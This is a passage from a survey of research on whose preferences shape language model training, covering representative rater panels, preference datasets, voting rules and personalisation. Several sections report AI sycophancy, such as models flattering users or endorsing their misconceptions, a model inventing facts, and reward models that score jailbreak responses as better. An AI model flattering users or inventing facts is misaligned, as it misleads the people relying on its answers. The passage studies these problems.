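This equals the hard-panel loss averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw. The soft panel can therefore represent many possible assemblies without depending on which one is drawn.

The team trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation. For comparison, they trained others on unweighted feedback from the full PRISM pool and on feedback from 230 raters from PRISM's own US-representative sample, and kept an untrained version of each. They judged the results against a constitution of 75 principles that a panel of Americans had written for an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all, then ranked the five models' answers to every question five times, with the answers in random order.

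The researchers combined these 15,000 rankings using six methods (Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce, Borda, Copeland, Kemeny-Young and Mallows). The hard panel came first under all six, followed by the US-representative sample, the soft panel, the full pool and the untrained model. The order was the same at each model size. At 8 billion parameters, the hard panel's model beat the full pool's in 61.8% of comparisons and the US-representative sample's in 57.6%. The soft panel's model beat the full pool's in only 52.0%, though this gap was wider than at the smaller sizes.

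The agreement of the six methods is weaker support than it may appear, because all six summarise the same rankings by the same judge. The soft panel represents the average of all possible hard panels, so representativeness alone does not explain why one hard panel did so much better. Sana and colleagues drew only one hard panel, and it may have done well by chance. Training repeatedly on fewer comparisons may also have helped, since the models trained on the two small datasets did better than those trained on the two large ones. To check part of this, the researchers shortened the training on the small datasets until those models had changed about as much as the others. The models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them shrank. None of the five models learned from 145 people drawn at random without quotas, which would have separated the effect of the quotas from that of a smaller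 group.

The cause of the soft panel's small advantage is similarly uncertain. Unlike the full pool's training, the soft panel's training gave each rater an equal say and then applied demographic weights. Some of the gain could have come from giving raters an equal say.

The panel met the quotas for US adults, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 were in the UK. The quotas also applied to one attribute at a time, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of people over 65 without the right number of older women. The researchers call demographic quotas imperfect proxies for values.

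Using the American constitution as the test also limits the result. The training data had quotas for US adults, and a panel recruited to resemble US adults wrote that constitution, so the experiment tests whether raters chosen to resemble Americans move a model towards principles that Americans endorsed. A panel in Nigeria or Japan might have written different principles and ranked the five models differently. The judge, GPT-5.2, also had to interpret what each principle required in a particular answer, and no member of the American panel checked its interpretations.

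## What does a rating reveal about what a person wants?

Developers usually ask raters which of two responses is better. Even if the raters are perfectly representative, their answers don't show why they preferred one response, how much they cared, or whether they would have preferred a response they weren't offered.

*CoVal*, an OpenAI dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), includes a prompt in which a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay" but never says what those beliefs are. Suppose response A drafts a conversation with a blank for the family's belief, and response B only suggests seeing a counsellor. Two raters choose A. The first thinks homosexuality is wrong and likes A because she could write that in the blank. The second likes it because he could write that there is nothing wrong with being gay. Their votes look identical in the training data.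 If a later model fills in the blank itself, one of these raters will object whichever belief it writes, and the developer could not have predicted that from their votes.

The gap between two reward scores reflects only how many people choose each response, not how strongly they prefer it. If 90 raters slightly prefer a breezy answer and 10 find it deeply insulting, the gap is about 2.2. The gap would be the same if the 90 loved the answer and the 10 barely minded it.

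### Answers that nobody offered

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Meta, gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If a model writes only secular replies, raters' choices among them won't reveal this difference. The researchers compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit.

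To find out how often this happens, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, with four responses to each. Three were hand-picked to differ in values, and the fourth was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The analysis used two dimensions from research on global values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression.

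People's choices varied widely on both dimensions in all five countries. Almost all the English answers from 21 language models fell at the secular and self-expressive end, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. When the researchers drew four answers from a model, as a developer collecting comparisons would, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help.

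When the researchers asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling because each response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

They then tested whether the wider choice made preferences easier to learn. A GPT-4o judge picked whichever response better fitted a given value, such as traditional values, and the team trained Llama models on its picks. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, the trained models beat their untrained versions only slightly more often than chance. With the more varied responses, the models whose weights the team had changed won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The judge applied the same standard in both cases, so the improvement came from the candidate responses. But the same judge also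 scored the results, and the experiment can't show whether people with traditional values would like the trained models.

Meta used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the rater's written reason.

### Finding the reasons in the choices

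Most datasets don't include raters' written reasons, so researchers have to infer what raters liked. They have usually picked a feature in advance, such as length or politeness, and checked whether raters favoured it. This method can only find preferences that researchers thought to look for. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues used a program to propose the features instead.

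The method first turns each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's list from the other's. The result captures how the two responses differ, but people can't read it. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for a typical pair. Because of this limit, each feature tends to represent one recurring difference, such as whether a response contains emojis. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what they have in common. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions fail this test.

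None of this uses a rating. The features show which preferences a dataset could measure, since raters can't express a preference about something that never varies. Only the last step brings in the raters' choices:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × feature difference + γ × length difference)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. A positive β means that raters tended to choose the response with more of the feature, after accounting for any general preference for longer responses.

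The researchers applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. They also partly matched people's own explanations. A language model judged that 60% of the written reasons in a sample from Community Alignment matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

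Some of the preferences they found were:

| Dataset | Who made the choices | Feature of the response | Change in its chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's paid raters | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's paid raters | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Paid participants | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
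| PRISM | Paid participants | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| LMArena | Visitors to a public site for comparing models | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Visitors to a public site for comparing models | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Paid raters in five countries | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Reddit users | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

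In the sustainability result, raters were probably rejecting irrelevant answers rather than environmentalism. When Movva and colleagues read the comparisons, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the prompt. Three-quarters of Community Alignment's raters also placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to mark down environmental advice in general, even when a user wants it. The irrelevant answers may be a side effect of asking a model for "diverse values", which can produce variety that no user would want.

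LMArena's visitors voted against refusals even when the request was toxic and the alternative was unsafe. Researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest and trained a reward model on the altered data. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other scores did not measurably fall. Reversing the votes made the reward model safer, but it overruled the people who had cast them. The votes don't show whether those people wanted the unsafe answer or were testing what a model would do, on a site built for trying models out.

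An average can also hide people who want the opposite. Community Alignment's raters strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

All these findings are correlations, so a feature may only accompany whatever raters actually liked. The method could also miss a preference for accurate answers. In the version published in 2026, Movva and colleagues explain that embeddings probably do not capture whether an answer is correct, which is one reason they left out mathematics and coding.

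### What people ask for in their own words

When people can write freely, they ask for accuracy more often than anything else. Before PRISM's participants talked to any model, a survey asked them to describe in two to five sentences how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers, and every other value appeared in less than a quarter.

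People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Most just wrote words like "factual" or "accurate". Of those who said more, some wanted every side of a question so that they could decide for themselves, and others wanted sources or expert consensus. Some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, and a few of them complained about political correctness. On a disputed question, a model that follows expert consensus would satisfy some of these people but look evasive or biased to others.

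People disagreed about other wishes. Of the 15% who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what it will say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. A vote between two responses cannot record the conditions that many people attached to their answers, such as that a model should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

These percentages are approximate because a second person, who sorted a tenth of the answers, agreed only moderately with the first. They also reflect what came to mind in a short survey. Someone who didn't mention privacy may still care about it, or may have taken it for granted.

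Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that models' persistent factual errors, despite this demand for truth, suggest that current training fails to identify what people want. That is possible, but models can also make errors because they lack the relevant information. More direct evidence comes from the 50 PRISM conversations they checked, in which they found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of these contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows how someone who sincerely wants the truth can still reward an inaccurate response.

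In a larger comparison, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the priorities PRISM's participants stated with 29,347 ratings they gave to responses. The survey had asked participants to rate the importance of qualities such as safety and creativity from 0 to 100. Length, which the survey never mentioned, had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at about 80 on average.

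Participants who cared more about a quality did not reliably favour responses that scored higher on the researchers' text measure of it, but they did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. At least part of the gap between what participants said they wanted and what they chose therefore comes from poor text measures, such as using cautious phrases to measure safety, rather than from people not knowing what they want.

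Specific complaints were more informative about length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later conversations. Most of this analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating on new data.

A few ratings from one person also reveal little about what that person wants. PRISM's participants typically held six conversations each, and adding personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices together improved predictions by 1.11 points. Chen and colleagues cite a similar result from *PRISM-X* (2026), which brought back 530 of the participants two years later and found that training a model on one person's preferences helped only marginally.

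### Asking for the reasons

The CoVal dataset records people's reasons alongside their choices. Its participants, about 1,000 people in 19 countries, came from an earlier OpenAI survey on how models should behave. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether a response should do what the criterion described or avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

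One criterion, for example, is that an answer about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy should give arguments on both sides. Another is that it should take a clear one-sided stance. Participants on average favoured the first and opposed the second. A developer can read and dispute these criteria, which isn't possible with a bare vote.

Turning them into a score brings back some of the old problems. Hitzig and colleagues weight each criterion as follows:

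weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average therefore has a weight of 10, the same as a criterion that one person writes and rates at 10. Participants never saw one another's written criteria, so nobody knows whether the others would have agreed with that person. The formula lets a criterion that only one person thought of count, but it also gives that person a lot of influence.

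The researchers also made a shorter version, CoVal-core, with up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt. For the parent's question about being gay, one of the four is to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The four omit the reason the first rater in the example above gave for choosing response A. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. Applying the criteria also takes judgment. The researchers credit a GPT-5 answer with meeting the criterion about same-sex relationships, although the answer left a blank for the family's belief, much as response A did.

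To test the scores, the researchers recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, and used 140 of the prompts. Participants ranked three responses to each prompt: the earlier crowd's favourite, a version of that favourite rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a response rewritten for general helpfulness. Individuals preferred the response with the higher CoVal score in just over 60% of comparisons. The researchers also averaged everyone's rankings into a single crowd ranking. The full version's scores matched the crowd's order for 75% of pairs, and the core version's scores matched it for 76%.

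Both results can be true because people disagree. For example, 10 people might judge four pairs of responses and split seven to three on each. A score that matches the majority on three pairs and the minority on the fourth agrees with the majority 75% of the time, but it predicts only 24 of the 40 individual choices (7 + 7 + 7 + 3), or 60%. Even a score that matched the majority every time would predict only 28 of the 40, or 70%. Averaging the choices removes this disagreement from the test, but the people who disagreed still use the model.

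The 75% may also be inflated, because one of the three responses was written with the criteria in mind. On the original four responses, the full version matched the crowd on 61% of pairs and the core version on 58%, even though the people who ranked those responses had also supplied the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses differed too much for a straightforward comparison.

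### Should the person who asked also rate the answer?

A prompt's author seems to be the best source for what they wanted, because they don't have to guess as InstructGPT's contractors did. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who called the choice between the author and somebody else as the rater "important and understudied". Schulman suspected, however, that sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response.

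Two of the PRISM conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked suggest that users sometimes judge answers better than outsiders would, and sometimes worse. In one, an expert on Italian comics questioned a model until he caught it inventing facts, which most hired raters would have missed. In the other, a user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. An outsider with no stake in the question might have rated those answers more fairly. Outsiders may also notice when an answer that pleases a user is bad for them.

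Having a stranger rate the responses does not remove the problem, however. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that in the company's data on which responses people found helpful, matching the user's beliefs strongly predicted which response they chose. They then showed independent people a user's misconception with two replies, one that corrected it and one that wrongly but persuasively agreed. These people had no belief of their own to defend, but they sometimes preferred the false reply, and they found it harder to tell the two apart as the misconceptions became more difficult. Changing who rates may therefore reduce the influence of flattery without making raters better at spotting errors.

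Ratings also do not explain all sycophancy. Anthropic's Claude 2 was already sycophantic before RLHF began. When the researchers selected responses that its reward model scored highly, one kind of sycophancy increased but others decreased.

A direct test would have both the person who wrote a prompt and a stranger rate the same responses, with a separate check of the facts. Community Alignment has raters judge responses both to their own prompts and to prompts set for them, but the prompts differ along with the rater's role, so comparing the two sets of ratings would not separate the effects. In the meantime, developers could ask the person who wrote the prompt whether a response met their need, and ask someone who knows the subject whether it is true.

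## How are conflicting preferences combined?

Raters often disagree about which response is best, and knowing exactly what each one prefers does not resolve the disagreement. A reward model combines their preferences into a single score for each response. This makes it a voting rule, though developers rarely describe it as one, and it can favour a response that would lose a majority vote.

Suppose raters compare three responses to one prompt. Of these raters, 60% rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The share of raters who prefer each response to each of the others is:

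| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A would win a majority vote against either B or C. But if the developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for each pair and fits the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns differences in score into probabilities, B gets the highest score. With A's score set at 0, B gets about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The fitted model predicts that raters will choose B over A 58% of the time, although only 40% of them would.

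This happens because no three scores can reproduce all the results in the table. The best fit only gets each response's average right:

average predicted win rate of a response = its average actual win rate

B's predicted win rates are 58% against A and 82% against C. They average 70%, as do its actual win rates of 40% and 100%. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so the response with the highest average win rate must get the highest score. Training can then magnify a small lead in score. With the drift penalty's weight β at 0.1, B's lead of 0.31 over A multiplies the odds that the model produces B rather than A by about 21.

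*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit always ranks responses in this way, given enough data and a separate score for every response. The ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. For every 100 raters in the example, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

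B is a defensible winner because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank A last. The Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable, which suits a product that has to serve everyone. Critics object that this tendency also rewards blandness.

The effect of removing C is harder to defend. A then beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind about either answer. C comes directly below B in everyone's ranking, so it could be a copy of B with a spelling mistake. In that case, B would have won because the language model wrote the same answer twice. Language models often produce several versions of one answer, so the number of versions in the data can affect the scores.

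Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives a response less weight when the data contain similar ones. The developer has to decide which responses count as similar. The mathematical guarantee assumes that raters split about evenly between near-identical responses, so it would not cover the spelling mistake, which every rater marks down. Halving the weights of B and C in the example reduces B's lead over A from 0.31 to about 0.11.

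Developers can also change the winner while preparing the data. Some ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the other votes as noise. In the example, A would then beat both B and C and come first. This is a different voting rule, called the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

### What the votes leave out

Neither rule accounts for how much the outcome matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford to go. Siththaranjan and colleagues also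 prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by their average benefit.

Raters' instructions can conflict too. HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, combines choices of the more helpful response with choices of the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce something harmful. The reward model trained on the harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of the jailbreaks, but it was no better than chance at identifying helpful responses. The one trained on both halves identified the more helpful response 68.2% of the time but scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of the jailbreaks.

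They then trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range indicates that people, or their instructions, disagree. Judging responses by the bottom of the range reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. This caution makes sense when the disagreement is about safety, but on a political question it could penalise anything that a minority strongly dislikes.

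### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer, but the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that every rule for combining rankings has to give something up. He considered four conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete ranking with no cycles, so it never puts A above B, B above C and C above A.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking does too.
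- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow's theorem shows that when there are at least three options, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. A developer who wants to combine rankings without a dictator must therefore relax at least one condition, usually the last. The Borda count relaxes that one, which is why removing C could reverse the order of A and B. The theorem does not show that fair compromise is impossible or that all non-dictatorial rules are equally bad.

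Many rules remain, and they can disagree completely. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A.

| Rule | How it works | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second place | C, B, A |
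| Instant runoff | Eliminate the option with the fewest first places, then count again | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Compare options in pairs, and drop the narrowest majority if the results form a cycle | B, C, A |

Each option wins under one of the rules. The majority preferences form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Whichever option a developer chooses, most voters prefer one of the others.

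A model can also avoid choosing a single winner by giving different answers at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that an answer drawn from it gets, on average, at least as many votes as any alternative it is compared with. In this example it picks A about 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery by comparing its responses with those from versions of itself, without first reducing the comparisons to one score per response.

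*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that when a developer sees only comparisons, no method has a smaller worst-case loss of average satisfaction than this one. RLHF's worst-case loss is at least about twice as large when raters nearly always choose the response they like more. These worst-case results do not show how much either method loses in practice. Another drawback of random answers is that two people who ask the same question may get conflicting advice.

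Actual reward models may not even satisfy Arrow's third condition. A reward model scores every response with the same set of weights, so adjusting it to fit one comparison changes its scores for others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can cause a simple kind of reward model to score a response below one that every rater liked less. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

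### Making the rule explicit

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should openly choose their rule for combining preferences, using social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into group decisions. In one of their proposals, several people rank the responses to each prompt, a published rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model predicts how different kinds of people would rate a response, and the developer combines the predictions for a simulated population that matches the people affected.

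They expect this to be fairer, less likely to miss something important, and more widely accepted. It would at least separate two questions that current training treats as one: whose preferences should count, and how to combine them. Sortition weighting, which gives raters influence according to their chance of selection for a representative panel, addresses only the first question. CoVal's shorter version also resolves disagreement, by dropping criteria that conflict with higher-rated ones.

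A developer that pays several people to rank responses to each prompt can afford fewer prompts. The simulated population avoids much of this cost but depends on accurate predictions. In PRISM, personal information barely improved predictions of individual choices. A developer could also try several rules and publish the one whose winner it already liked. Choosing the rule before seeing the votes would prevent this, and outsiders could check whether the developer had followed it.

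An open rule also makes it easier for raters to manipulate the result. In the first example, A's supporters could claim to prefer C to B. This would lower B's average win rate from 0.7 to 0.4 and raise C's to 0.5, so A would win with 0.6. Raters can also manipulate numerical ratings. Conitzer and colleagues imagine someone who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 while two others give it 6. By reporting 0, that person pulls the average down from 5 to 4, closer to the rating they want. The median stays at 6, so a developer could remove this incentive by using medians. But every reasonable way of choosing a winner from rankings sometimes rewards misreporting. One hired rater among thousands has little reason to misreport, but an organised group of users might try it.

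### The average or the worst-off group?

How to treat a minority is a moral question as well as a technical one. Suppose 80% of users belong to one group and 20% to another, and a developer can measure how well a response satisfies each group on a scale from 0 to 1. Response X scores 0.9 with the larger group and 0.2 with the smaller. Response Y scores 0.7 with the larger group and 0.6 with the smaller.

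The average favours X:

X: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Y: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68

A max-min rule picks the response with the highest figure for its worst-off group. It chooses Y, because Y's lower figure is 0.6 and X's is 0.2. Switching from X to Y lowers the larger group's figure by 0.2 and raises the smaller group's by 0.4, so Y would also have the higher average if the smaller group made up more than a third of users. The max-min rule doesn't depend on group size, so it would choose Y even if the smaller group were 1% of users.

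Nash welfare, one of the rules between these two, multiplies everyone's satisfaction together, which penalises very low values. It narrowly favours Y here, but would favour X if the smaller group's share fell below about 19%.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned the max-min rule into a training method. Its algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then refits each reward model to its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. While training the language model, the algorithm finds the group that the model currently satisfies least and adjusts the model to increase that group's reward.

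For comparison, they fitted a single reward model to two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, it predicted one group's choices with 66.8% accuracy and the other's with 70.4%. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 71.6% for the larger group and 42% for the smaller, which is worse than chance.

They then trained versions of Tulu2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and compared each with the original. On one pair of groups, the max-min version won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A version trained with ordinary RLHF, on ten times as much data from the majority as from the minority, won 55.1% by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. In this test, protecting the minority therefore did not lower the win rate by the majority's standards.

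That would be surprising if the two groups wanted incompatible things, but the experiments do not show that they did. GPT-4 simulated the raters and also judged the results, which came from only 50 prompts. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, one simulated group wanted positive reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both. On whether abortion should be legal, for example, helping one group may require disappointing the other.

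The choice of groups matters as much as the rule. A max-min rule that protects religious minorities may overlook people with disabilities, and dividing people into smaller and smaller groups eventually gives a veto to whoever is hardest to please. The rule also needs satisfaction scores that mean the same thing for every group, which reward models fitted to comparisons do not provide. Adding a point to all of one group's scores doesn't change its predicted choices, but it can stop the group from counting as the worst off.

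Collecting slightly more data from each person would help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to distinguish widespread indifference from an even split between two strongly opposed camps, but only under certain assumptions about how people choose.

### An experiment with real raters

Much of the work on combining preferences is theoretical or uses simulated people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person judged five responses to prompts related to gender, rating each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. On average, about three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

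Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated responses as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on different parts of the data by direct preference optimisation, then had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on the same measure than those trained on Black participants'. They describe these differences as 3 to 5 percentage points.

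These results show that the choice of raters can change a model, but not that one group's feedback makes it better. GPT-4o-mini judged the models by its own standard of emotional awareness. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' standard could also be closer to that of white or liberal participants. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might score lower and still suit Black users better.

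How the researchers processed the ratings had larger effects. They trained models to be less toxic using different rating scales and different ways of handling disagreement, and compared them with untrained versions:

| What the researchers varied | Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| Rating scale | Three points | −0.225 |
| Rating scale | Two points | −0.198 |
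| Disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Disagreement | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Disagreement | Keep the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Disagreement | Keep one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Disagreement | Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and the five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than the two-point scale. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety and that developers lose some of it when they discard minority ratings.

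The amount of data could instead explain these differences. Keeping every rating gave the models 5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses, while keeping one person's rating left only one per response. Raters were unanimous on only about 15% of responses, so the version that kept only unanimous ratings probably had fewer than 300 to learn from. The two-point scale also reduced the data by leaving out neutral ratings. But averaging also leaves one rating per response, and it worked almost as well as keeping them all, so the number of ratings is unlikely to explain the whole advantage over majority voting.

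A model can also become less toxic without representing people more fairly. Keeping a minority's ratings may have helped because these raters noticed harms that others missed, in which case they were, in Coyne's terms, providing evidence. The experiment does not test whether they would feel that the resulting model had taken their views into account.

### Several defaults and personalisation

The rules above assume that everyone must get the same answer. If the developer in the earlier example gave X to the larger group and Y to the smaller one, the groups' satisfaction would be 0.9 and 0.6, for an average of 0.84. That average is higher than it would be if everyone got the same response, and the smaller group is as satisfied as it would be if everyone got Y.

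Developers could offer separate models to groups with conflicting preferences, which Conitzer and colleagues compare to diners who cannot agree on a restaurant and split up. Each country could have its own default model, or a developer could collect feedback first and then group people who want similar things. The researchers also warn that separate models could divide people unnecessarily, and that models with different goals could come into conflict when they interact. Some institutions, such as a national government, may also need one system for everyone. These objections are strongest where people share a decision or its consequences, and weaker when the models differ only in how formal they sound.

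Someone must also decide which default a user gets. Demographic groups are a poor guide because their members disagree. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within six groups and found values from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is no better than chance. A default for conservatives or for women would therefore suit many of them poorly. Letting users choose their own default avoids stereotyping them, provided they understand the options.

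A model can also present several views in one answer, so the developer does not have to sort users into groups. Such answers tend to be longer, however, and on a factual question they can make a weakly supported claim look as credible as a well-supported one.

Personalisation fits the model to each user. Training a separate model for each person would need far more data than most people provide, so researchers usually identify a few common patterns of preference and estimate how strongly each applies to a given user. Someone who likes short, informal answers can then get them without changing the answers other people get.

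Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. The PRISM participant who dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda might get a model that agreed with him. A common proposal is to let users change only some features of answers, such as length and tone, while applying the same standards of accuracy and safety to everyone.

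Such limits also protect people outside the conversation. A user who wants help humiliating a colleague may rate the result highly, but the colleague never gets to rate it. People also disagree about where to draw the limits, and the developer cannot settle this by setting different limits for each user.

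## How do deployed products learn from their users?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained a model once, on judgments they had collected beforehand. People who use a product daily keep reacting to it, and its developer can train on their new reactions repeatedly. Companies rarely explain how they do this. The most detailed accounts come from Cursor, which makes software for programmers, and Meta. The companies themselves reported all the figures for their commercial products.

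### Two systems from 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this process at Anthropic, in which paid crowdworkers took the place of users. For about five weeks, the crowdworkers chatted with the company's newest experimental models and chose the better of two replies at each turn. Roughly once a week, the researchers added the new choices to the old ones, trained a new reward model and language model, and gave the crowdworkers the result.

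The weekly updates supplied very good responses, which the reward model had seldom seen before. These were also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between the earliest model's responses but only 67% of choices between the weekly models' responses. RLHF also tends to make a model's responses more alike, so the team gave the crowdworkers several versions of the model at the same time to keep the data varied.

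Bai and colleagues tested whether newer data helped, rather than just more data, by training two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One learned only from comparisons of the earliest model's responses. The other learned from an equal mixture of those, comparisons from the weekly models, and comparisons from an intermediate method that generated several responses and showed the one the reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. The result supports collecting new comparisons as a model improves, though it can't separate the effects of the weekly updates and the intermediate method. Meta trained Llama 2 on a similar weekly cycle with crowdworkers, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

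Meta had already tried learning from the public in August 2022, when it opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States on a public website. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that conversations with paid workers may not reflect what people want to talk about. The chatbot did not change as people talked to it. The paper's title describes an agent that "continually" learns, but a footnote explains that training would happen in large successive batches.

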